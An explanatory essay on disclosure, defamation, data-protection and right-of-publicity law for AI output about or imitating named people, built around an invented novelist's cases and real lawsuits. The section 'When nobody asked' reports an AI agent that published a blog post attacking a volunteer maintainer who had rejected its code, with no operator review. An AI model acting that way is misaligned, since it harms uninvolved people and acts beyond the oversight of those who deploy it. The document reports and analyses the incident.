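# Disclosure duties when AI output speaks about or for a named person

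## What does it mean for AI output to speak about, for or in the manner of a named person?

People use AI systems to write biographies, draft letters, answer email, clone voices and compose songs. Much of that output concerns a named person, meaning a real individual, living or dead, whom the output names or makes recognisable. Disclosure here means telling somebody that AI had a part in the output, or on whose behalf an AI system is acting.

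Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to mark AI-made content so that software can detect it, and to label deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties in detail. American law has mostly started with the rights of the person being imitated. State law recognises a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice, and states are now adding civil and criminal liability for AI impersonation, according to *Is This Real?* (September 2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein.

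A labelling duty informs whoever sees or hears the content, while a right of publicity gives the person in it a say over whether anyone may use it. Which matters more depends on how the output relates to the person.

### Three kinds of content

Content about a person makes claims about them without pretending to come from them. An encyclopaedia entry is the clearest example. When such content is faulty, it is usually because a claim is false.

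Attributed content is presented as a person's own words, voice, image or act, such as a sentence in quotation marks, a cloned voice on the radio or an email from the person's address. It counts as attributed because of how it is presented, whether or not anybody believes it. A satirical video in which a minister seems to confess is attributed content even if every viewer knows it is a joke.

Content in a person's style imitates how someone writes, sings or draws without claiming to be theirs.

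The categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026) distinguishes depicting a person from simulating one. Someone who paints a celebrity from a photograph, or draws a crude caricature of a politician, interprets the subject through their own skill, and the result does not pass for something the subject did. Deepfake software instead uses the subject's face or voice as raw material for a new performance. On this view the caricature is content about a person and the AI video is attributed content, which seems right. But the distinction relies on biometric data, and an invented quotation can attribute words to someone without using any. Kirkpatrick's broader idea, that people have an interest in being the sole origin of the acts attributed to them, fits the quotation better.

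The line between imitating a person's style and replicating the person is also unclear. The European Commission lists AI-generated music resembling the individual style of existing artists among its examples of creative deepfakes, so an imitation in sound can fall in the same legal class as a replica. The legal definition leaves out text, so it doesn't cover imitations in prose. One output can also fall into two categories. For example, a biography with an invented quotation is content about its subject that also contains attributed content.

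Attributed content divides again by whether the person agreed, and to what. Kirkpatrick imagines somebody re-enacting a pornographic film actor's existing scene frame by frame with a body double, using software to put the actor's face on the double. The original film is public and the copy reveals nothing new, but the actor agreed to that film and not to this use of their face. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would similarly tie permission to particular uses. It would give people a right to authorise digital replicas, realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A living adult's licence would generally be valid only in writing, with a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and for no more than ten years.

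### Eight cases about one novelist

The situations below all involve an invented novelist, Hanne Brockett. Keeping the person the same makes it easier to see what else changes.

| Case | What happens | Kind of content | Brockett's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biography | A reader asks a chatbot for an account of Brockett's life. Most of it is right, but it includes a court ruling against her for plagiarism. No such case exists. | About her | None |
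| The quotation | A journalist uses AI to help write an article on library closures. The draft has a sentence in quotation marks under Brockett's name that she never spoke or wrote, and the magazine prints it. | Attributed | None |
| The letter | Brockett has an AI system draft a letter to her translator. She reads it, changes two lines and signs it. | Attributed | To the exact words |
| The email | An AI agent with access to her mailbox turns down a festival invitation in her name. She has told it to handle invitations and never reads the message. | Attributed | To the task, not the words |
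| The advert | A bookshop chain clones her voice from old interviews and runs a radio advert in which the voice recommends its loyalty card. | Attributed | None |
| The satire | A comedian posts an AI-made video in which Brockett awards herself a literary prize and weeps with gratitude. | Attributed | None |
| The chat | A fan has a chatbot play Brockett and talks to it for an evening. Nobody else sees the conversation. | Attributed | None |
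| The story | A writer has an AI system produce a ghost story in Brockett's manner and publishes it under his own name. | In her style | None |

The letter and the email look much alike to the people who receive them. Software composed both, and Brockett wanted both sent, but she read only the letter. The chat differs from both because its only audience is the person who set it up, who knows that Brockett is not there.

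### The audience's interest and the named person's

The audience has an interest in not forming false beliefs about who is speaking, whether an event happened or whether a claim is true. The named person has an interest in the accuracy of what people read about her and in control over who speaks as her.

Harm to the audience and harm to the named person can occur separately. If the advert opened with a clear spoken notice that the voice is an AI clone, listeners would know what they were hearing, but Brockett's voice would still be promoting loyalty cards for a shop she has never dealt with. Brockett has read and signed the letter, so she has nothing to complain of. If anyone has lost something, it is the translator, who may think Brockett found the words herself, and a label would serve only the translator.

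Kirkpatrick explains why the notice is not enough in a case like the advert. Suppose A owes B £50 and means to pay. B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The cheque accurately records the debt, and B has only the money A owed, yet B has wronged A by taking over A's authority to approve the payment. The cheque would still be a forgery if B openly admitted what he had done. On this account, a watermark or disclaimer on a deepfake may keep viewers from being misled, but it cannot give the maker the missing permission.

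Kirkpatrick means the argument to cover even a pornographic deepfake that its maker keeps entirely private. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whose work Kirkpatrick discusses, find it "not obvious" that the maker does anything inherently wrong in that case. Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions here are at a stalemate and offers the account to those who already think such deepfakes are wrong. So the chat, which has one willing participant and no public, is a much weaker case for Brockett than the advert.

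A label can sometimes help the person named. Some harms depend on the audience's false belief, as when readers think less of Brockett because they suppose she really said something. A notice that people see and understand can prevent part of that harm. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Veale and Borgesius argued that disclosure under the first draft of the EU's deepfake rule might only partially help the person depicted, and that the remedy seemed aimed at misled audiences. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) makes the same criticism of the final Act, citing victims of pornographic deepfakes as people whom a rule for recipients neglects.

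The Commission states in its guidelines that complying with Article 50 does not make a use lawful, and that deployers must also respect the laws that protect a person's image and voice. Under the NO FAKES bill, a defendant could not defend a lawsuit with a notice that AI produced the replica or a disclaimer that the use was unauthorised. The bill is not law, because Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September 2026, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. Disclosure could still matter in some cases under the bill, which exempts replicas in documentary and biographical works unless they create the false impression of an authentic recording. A clear notice would presumably help to dispel that impression.

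Labels also serve the audience imperfectly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people judge labelled content less accurate, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelled messages persuaded people nearly as well as unlabelled ones.

### Kinds of disclosure

A visible label is a visual or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. The Commission expects people to be able to perceive it without special tools or extra steps. A machine-readable mark is a watermark or piece of metadata that lets software detect AI-made content. Someone listening to the bookshop's advert would learn nothing from such a mark, so the Commission does not let deepfake publishers rely on it alone.

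A disclaimer is a general warning that output may be wrong or that a person had no part in it. A familiar example is the line at the foot of a chatbot window. Because that line is the same for every answer, it gives a reader of Brockett's biography no more reason to doubt the plagiarism ruling than to doubt her date of birth.

A statement of who the principal is names the person an AI agent acts for. The Commission's guidelines require providers to design agents that disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for, so that people can trace who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the result. The festival that gets Brockett's email needs this statement more than a notice that only discloses the use of AI, because its organisers want to know whether the email gives her decision.

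That difference bears on what a label should contain. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that people who ask for AI labels mostly want to know how AI was involved, who checked the result and how. A note in an academic paper saying that AI helped with editing and that the authors reviewed everything gives them this information, but a yes-or-no label does not. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* grants that such labels may deter careless deception, but argues that they also stigmatise honest work and lend false confidence to unlabelled content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) proposes a related test of whether AI materially changes the communicative status of the content, not merely whether someone used it. By that test, AI has changed the letter little, since it remains Brockett's letter, but has changed the quotation completely, because what looks like a report of her words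 is an invention.

All of these notices go to the audience or its software, not to Brockett. Data protection law comes closest to requiring a disclosure to her. The Commission notes that when a deepfake includes information about an identifiable living person, the deployer needs a legal basis for using that person's data and must inform the person about the use. The rule would not help a dead novelist or her heirs, because it covers only living people.

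### Who could disclose

In EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name. Providers have to build in the machine-readable marks and the notice that people are dealing with AI. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers have to label deepfakes and some published text. Authority means deciding whether and how to use the system, and it does not require technical control. If the bookshop chain commissions an advert and leaves all decisions about AI to an agency, the agency is the deployer, not the chain. A company that builds its own voice-cloning tool and uses it for adverts is both provider and deployer.

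A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, lists prominent markings among the measures that the largest platforms may adopt against systemic risks. Users do some of the work through reporting tools. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* warns that users may not recognise AI-made content reliably, and that some may allege a deepfake for strategic reasons.

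The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that private users have no labelling duty under the Act, even when they post deepfakes on social media. The exemption ends where someone regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity. A comedian who earns a living from videos like the one of Brockett is therefore a deployer, while a fan who makes the same video for fun is not. The provider must mark the output in both cases. In the guidelines' example, someone who puts deepfakes on a personal Christmas card need not label them, but the company behind the image generator must still mark them.

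Those who have disclosure duties do not always have the facts they need to meet them. A provider knows that its system made the output, but usually cannot tell whether Brockett agreed to it, or whether a court ever ruled against her. The bookshop chain knows that it never asked her. A platform may not know whether she agreed, and may not even know that AI was involved unless the mark survived the upload. Brockett knows what she agreed to, but she may never find out that the chat took place, or hear the advert.

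## When an AI makes claims about a real person, is a warning that it may be wrong enough?

Brockett may also never see the chatbot biography with the invented plagiarism ruling. If she finds it, her most obvious claim is for defamation, the law that protects reputation against false statements. The company behind the chatbot will probably reply that it warned every user that the chatbot can make mistakes. A Georgia court gave that reply a good deal of weight in 2025. A Munich court rejected it in 2026, and a Delaware judge has put off deciding.

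### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary by state, but people suing for defamation in the US generally have to show that someone made a false statement of fact about them, that it reached at least one other person, that the publisher was at fault, and that harm followed. Each of these requirements is hard to apply to chatbots.

A statement counts as defamation only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. A chatbot's answer can read like an encyclopaedia entry while a notice underneath warns against relying on it, so the two sides in a lawsuit can argue about whether a reasonable reader would go by the answer or the notice.

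Legally, a statement is published when it reaches anyone other than the claimant, so nothing is published if Brockett is the only person who ever asks the chatbot the question. A newspaper prints the same text for everybody, but a chatbot may give each user a different answer. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that this makes it hard to establish how many people saw a falsehood.

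Fault concerns what the publisher knew and how much care it took. Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A court can ask what a newspaper's reporter and editor knew, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

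In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and Tedone expects claimants to struggle to prove it if the only reader did not believe the falsehood. Some American states, however, presume harm if the accusation is grave enough.

AI companies seem to lack a defence that other online services rely on. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that it does not cover AI-generated content.

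### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted passages of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then pasted in a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read it. After he tried the same link twice more, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint, and within about 90 minutes he knew that the summary was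 false.

Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ended the case without a trial. She gave three independent grounds, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". Before the false summary appeared, Riehl had read in ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link. Soon after the summary, he read that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned of errors. Riehl also knew from experience that the chatbot sometimes produced fiction, and he did not believe the summary.

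The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason also treated the company's warnings as evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a product known to invent things was itself negligent, but Cason answered that this would make any company running a large language model liable for every mistake, however careful it was. She also found that Walters was a public figure who had to prove actual malice, and that he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

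The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered none.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI on two questions, what the words meant and whether the company was careless. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends this result because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots produce. A newspaper that prints a chatbot's falsehood unchecked can still lose a lawsuit. But if users read and believe the falsehood and no newspaper prints it, the person named has nobody else to sue.

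Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much, and says that if such disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, suits of this kind would be pointless. The facts were unusual because Riehl had the real complaint, and two of the warnings he received, about the link and the date, concerned his own question. Someone who asks a chatbot about Hanne Brockett sees only the disclaimer at the bottom of the window.

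### The suits over Google's AI answers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reported that former customers cancelled after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued. The company blames an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. It sued Google in March 2025 and wants more than $100 million. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026. If Wolf River can prove its account, customers believed the false claim and acted on it, which Riehl never did.

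The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a different advantage because he complained early and repeatedly. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He publicly alerted Google and its chief executive, and an employee wrote to him about it. In July and August 2025 he sent two notices to Google's legal department. By his account, Google's AI tools then produced 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October, including that he had raped a minor, had a criminal record, and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

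In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. Google had argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable user could rely on the answers, and that they ruled out malice. Adams would not weigh the warnings yet, because the court had no evidence of their wording, their prominence, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them. By contrast, Cason ruled on Walters's claim only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require a recipient to have believed the statement. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

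Some of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot itself, which said that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI unreliable about everything except these claims. Adams called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational" but let it stand, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible. The chatbot's statements look like poor evidence, since it could have made up the user count just as it could make up a criminal record.

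Starbuck's notices to Google matter more than a general warning. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggested that if Google kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew of them, this might be enough to show actual malice. A warning that AI makes mistakes does not address this, because Google would have known about these particular mistakes.

Starbuck had also sued Meta, in April 2025, over false output that placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, so the case produced no ruling on Meta's warnings.

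In the clearest rejection of the warning defence, a Munich court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for AI Overviews that made false and defamatory claims about companies, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges found the overview was "a self-contained statement" and that nothing in it alerted the reader to its unreliability. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reported that a search returned a similar answer even after the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning. The court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal.

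According to a summary by the security company Jetstream Security, the judges also reasoned that the victims would have had no remedy without a claim over the AI answer, because the linked sources had never made the accusations.

### The duty of accuracy

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). He could not easily have sued for defamation, because he had asked the question himself.

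Data protection law applies even if no third party reads the falsehood. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian digital rights group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the processing must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes of the processing. The person concerned does not have to prove that anyone believed the data or that the data caused harm.

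In *AI hallucinations*, noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". The argument is strong because the duty is to keep personal data accurate, and a disclaimer affects what readers believe without correcting the data. A credit agency could not meet that duty by printing "some entries may be wrong" on every report while keeping a false bankruptcy on somebody's file.

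OpenAI's best reply probably rests on the words "reasonable" and "purposes". It could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to generate text, that no developer can guarantee every sentence about a person, and that reducing errors and warning users is all anyone can reasonably do. This resembles Cason's worry about holding companies liable for every mistake. But people who ask "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" want to know who he is, and a warning doesn't erase or correct anything. The reply is therefore a better defence of imperfect accuracy than of disclaimers.

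Correcting false output is also technically difficult. When noyb complained about a wrong date of birth in 2024, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT now searches the web for information about people and no longer produces the murder story. noyb suspects that the data behind the story remains in the models, and Sardeli objects to companies hiding false information from users while still processing it internally. The GDPR does not protect companies, so Wolf River could not have used it even in Europe.

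### Warnings tied to the claim

A general disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it becomes less useful as models improve and users have little reason to check each answer. Jetstream Security describes a test that The New York Times commissioned from the start-up Oumi, which ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Tedone argues that as people come to trust AI, courts will find it harder to hold that a reasonable user would not take its output as fact.

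SimpleQA covers general knowledge, so those figures do not show how often models make false claims about people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about people, and o4-mini on 48%. Both models are now old, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts, not private individuals like Holmen. Neither test measures harm, since a wrong birthplace counts as much as a false conviction.

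A cited source lets the reader check a claim, but the source has to support it. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October alleging that the falsehoods had continued.

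Subtler errors can survive even when the source is real. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of securities fraud, but a court found only that an offering should have been registered. Grybniak then settled without admitting the SEC's allegations. He is now suing Google and X over AI answers that said a federal court had found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted his suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. It concluded that the SEC had accused him of fraud but that the reference to a court ruling seemed wrong. A system that checked only whether its source mentioned fraud would miss the difference between an accusation and a ruling.

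An AI system's statement of uncertainty can help or harm, depending on its wording. For example, "I found no record of a court ruling against Brockett" is useful to a reader, but "Brockett may have lost a plagiarism case" spreads the accusation while sounding careful.

Refusing to assert the claim protects the named person best, but only if the model keeps refusing when the user persists. ChatGPT correctly refused when Riehl first gave it a link, and invented claims only after he kept trying. Refusing also withholds useful information when the damaging claim is true and well documented, as with a politician's fraud conviction, and blocking a name can block answers about everyone who shares it. But when an accusation of crime against a private person has no source, refusing to repeat it deprives the reader of nothing reliable.

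### When nobody asked

The people discussed so far were all described in answers to someone's question. In February 2026, by contrast, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh had closed a small code change proposed by an account called crabby-rathbun, and the account replied with a link to a blog post criticising him (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh was harmed again when an Ars Technica story about the affair attributed to him quotations that an AI tool had invented.

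The post exists, but it is less certain how independently the agent acted. Its operator later claimed, anonymously, to have set it up with the agent software OpenClaw as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator told the agent to blog often, answered its questions with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and did not read the attack before it went online. The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites the speed of the research and writing, the factual errors, and an apology the agent posted soon afterwards. One reason to doubt this explanation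 is that nobody can verify the operator's story.

A label would have done little for Shambaugh, who needed the name of the person responsible. Readers could already tell that the account was an AI agent, and the attack still reached the public and named him. A defamation claim would also be difficult because much of the post was opinion, which defamation law mostly doesn't cover. The obvious defendant for any false factual claims is the operator, who gave the agent a blog and told it not to ask. But the operator has stayed anonymous, and used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

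## What rights do people have over their name, face and voice, and does a label satisfy them?

Hanne Brockett would object to the use of her voice in the bookshop chain's radio advert, even if the advert contains no false statement about her. American law has given people some control over such uses for more than a century, mostly regardless of whether the audience knew what it was seeing or hearing.

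### The right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The ruling was unpopular, and in 1903 the state legislature passed what are now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51, which now also covers voices, lets the person sue for damages and for an order stopping the use.

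Courts treated this as a right to privacy, so people could forbid a use but could not sell anyone else the power to forbid it. This was a problem for companies that paid celebrities for exclusive deals. Haelan Laboratories had contracts to put baseball players' photographs on the cards it sold with chewing gum, and its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan. In Haelan Laboratories v. Topps (1953), a federal appeals court held that people also have a "right of publicity" in the value of their photograph, and can grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing it. New York's courts later refused to recognise this right apart from the statute, but many other states adopted it.

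A person who brings a right of publicity claim does not have to show that the use was likely to confuse anyone. A federal appeals court made this point in 1989, after the dancer Ginger Rogers sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. The court contrasted the right of publicity with false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which does require a likelihood of confusion.

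California's version, section 3344 of the Civil Code, dates from 1971. A claimant has to show that the defendant knowingly used the claimant's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising, without consent, and that this caused injury. A successful claimant can recover at least $750 even without proving a larger loss. California judges have also developed a broader claim, which protects a person's identity and applies even if the use was not knowing.

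Bette Midler had to rely on the broader, judge-made claim. Ford's advertising agency wanted her to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then licensed the song, hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. In Midler v. Ford (1988), a federal appeals court held that section 3344 did not apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own. But it allowed the judge-made claim because a company that deliberately imitates a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

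Tom Waits refuses on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay's advertising agency wanted a Doritos jingle modelled on "Step Right Up", a Waits song that mocks advertising. It hired a Dallas musician who could imitate Waits's gravelly voice, and went ahead despite a lawyer's warning of the risk. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), a federal appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages.

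Neither court had to decide whether a notice that the singer was an imitator would have helped the defendants. The reasoning in Midler suggests it would not, because the company would still have benefited from a voice it had failed to hire. Waits is a little less clear because the trial judge told jurors to ask whether the imitation was good enough for people who knew Waits's voice to believe he was singing. An advertiser could argue that a prominent notice prevents that belief.

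States differ on what they protect and for how long.

| State | What it protects | After death |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Name, picture, likeness and voice, in advertising or trade | 40 years, under a separate statute for people who lived in the state when they died |
| California | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and identity more broadly under judge-made law | 70 years |
| Tennessee | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the right commercially |
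| Indiana | All of these and also gestures and mannerisms, if they have commercial value | 100 years |

Brockett could bring a strong claim over the advert in most of these states. Her claim would be weaker if the shop used only a voice of the same general type, since Midler and Waits both had voices that the public knew. The magazine's invented quotation uses her name, but it appears in an article about libraries, and courts generally do not treat news reporting as advertising or trade. A lawsuit over the use of writers' names in Grammarly, a writing assistant, will test how far these older laws apply when AI software attributes text to people.

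The commercial requirement also leaves out some of the worst uses of voice cloning. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a high school near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director had made it with AI. Eiswert received threats, but nobody had used his voice to sell anything. The athletic director went to jail for four months for disrupting the school.

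### Laws written for AI

Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, whether real or simulated, so it covers the kind of imitation that the Californian statute did not cover in Midler's case. The Act also applies beyond advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be sued, as can anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas.

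California passed two laws the same year. AB 2602 protects performers who might sign away their voice in a contract clause that nobody explained. Under the law, a clause letting a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the terms nor a union agreement covering them. Under AB 1836, anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, programme or recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for news, satire, criticism and some biographical work.

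Under a New York law that took effect in 2021, a producer who used a digital replica of a dead performer as a fictional character in a scripted film was liable only if the use was likely to make the public think the heirs had authorised it. The producer could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in related adverts. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that requires consent from the performer's heirs or executors, so a disclaimer alone is no longer enough.

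If the only harm is a false belief about endorsement, the early version was a reasonable compromise, because audiences would know that the family had not approved and film-makers could still work. But a family that finds a performance degrading gains little from a note in the credits that it never agreed.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took small jobs through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, from anonymous clients who turned out to work for the AI voice company Lovo. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. By their account, the client told Lehrman his recordings were for academic research and told Sage hers were test scripts for radio adverts. In 2023, on a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes, Lehrman heard a chatbot speak in what sounded like his own voice. The actors allege that Lovo had cloned both their voices and was selling the clones to subscribers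 as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed some of the actors' claims against Lovo and let others continue. The false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act failed because the actors' voices were the product Lovo was selling, not a sign to customers of who made or endorsed it. Most of the copyright claims also failed, because copyright protects a particular recording but doesn't stop others from imitating the voice in it. But Oetken held that section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which grew out of the Roberson case over flour posters, covers a digital clone of a voice. The claims for breach of contract and under state consumer law also survived.

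Lovo's subscribers knew they were buying synthetic voices, and nobody told them that Lehrman or Sage was speaking, so in that sense the product was already honestly labeled. The label did not defeat the claim under section 51, which requires the actors' written consent to this use. The ruling came before trial, so the actors still had to prove their account. It also leaves open how closely a voice must resemble the original when a developer blends many speakers into one.

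### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would turn this patchwork into a national right. The 2026 version is the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, and the amended text (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026) went to the full Senate six days later.

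The right covers digital replicas, which the bill defines as new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representations that are readily identifiable as an individual's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the person's performance. The definition excludes authorised remixing and remastering, text, and the use of a name alone. The bill would therefore give Brockett a claim over the advert, but not over the invented quotation, the false biography, a ghost story in her manner or the fan's typed conversation with a chatbot playing her. Even a spoken version of that conversation would not give her a claim while it stayed private, because liability depends on making the replica available to the public.

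The committee's amended text requires living adults to sign licences themselves, whereas the earlier text let a representative sign for them. People cannot assign the right during their lifetime, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. A licence for a child needs a court's approval, lasts at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. The limits on a licence's duration and wording do not apply where a union agreement deals with digital replicas. A replica made under a valid licence can stay in use, on the licensed terms, after the licence expires.

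After a person's death, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, until 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use in the previous two years. The committee said that having a recording on sale counts as use, so the heirs of a singer whose albums remain available should be able to renew easily. The heirs of someone who never appeared in a commercial recording would probably lose the right after ten years.

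The bill excludes replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage when they are relevant to the subject, and replicas in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" that serve the public interest. It also excludes fleeting uses and some documentary and biographical uses. The exclusions do not apply when a replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

Under the Senate bill to protect name, image, likeness and voice, someone who finds an unauthorised replica online can send the platform a notice, and the platform must remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites built around user uploads must also remove later copies that match the removed material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. The platform can then choose whether to restore the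 material, since the bill sets out what a provider must do if it "opts to replace" it. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, instead describes the content as restored if nobody sues within 14 days.

Someone who posts a replica, such as a comedian with a two-minute video, has to do more to defend it than the person complaining does to have it removed. The person complaining can sign electronically and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The person who posted it must sign by hand before a notary, make a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. A false notice or counter-notice costs its sender at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as making a false one. These penalties may discourage careless complaints.

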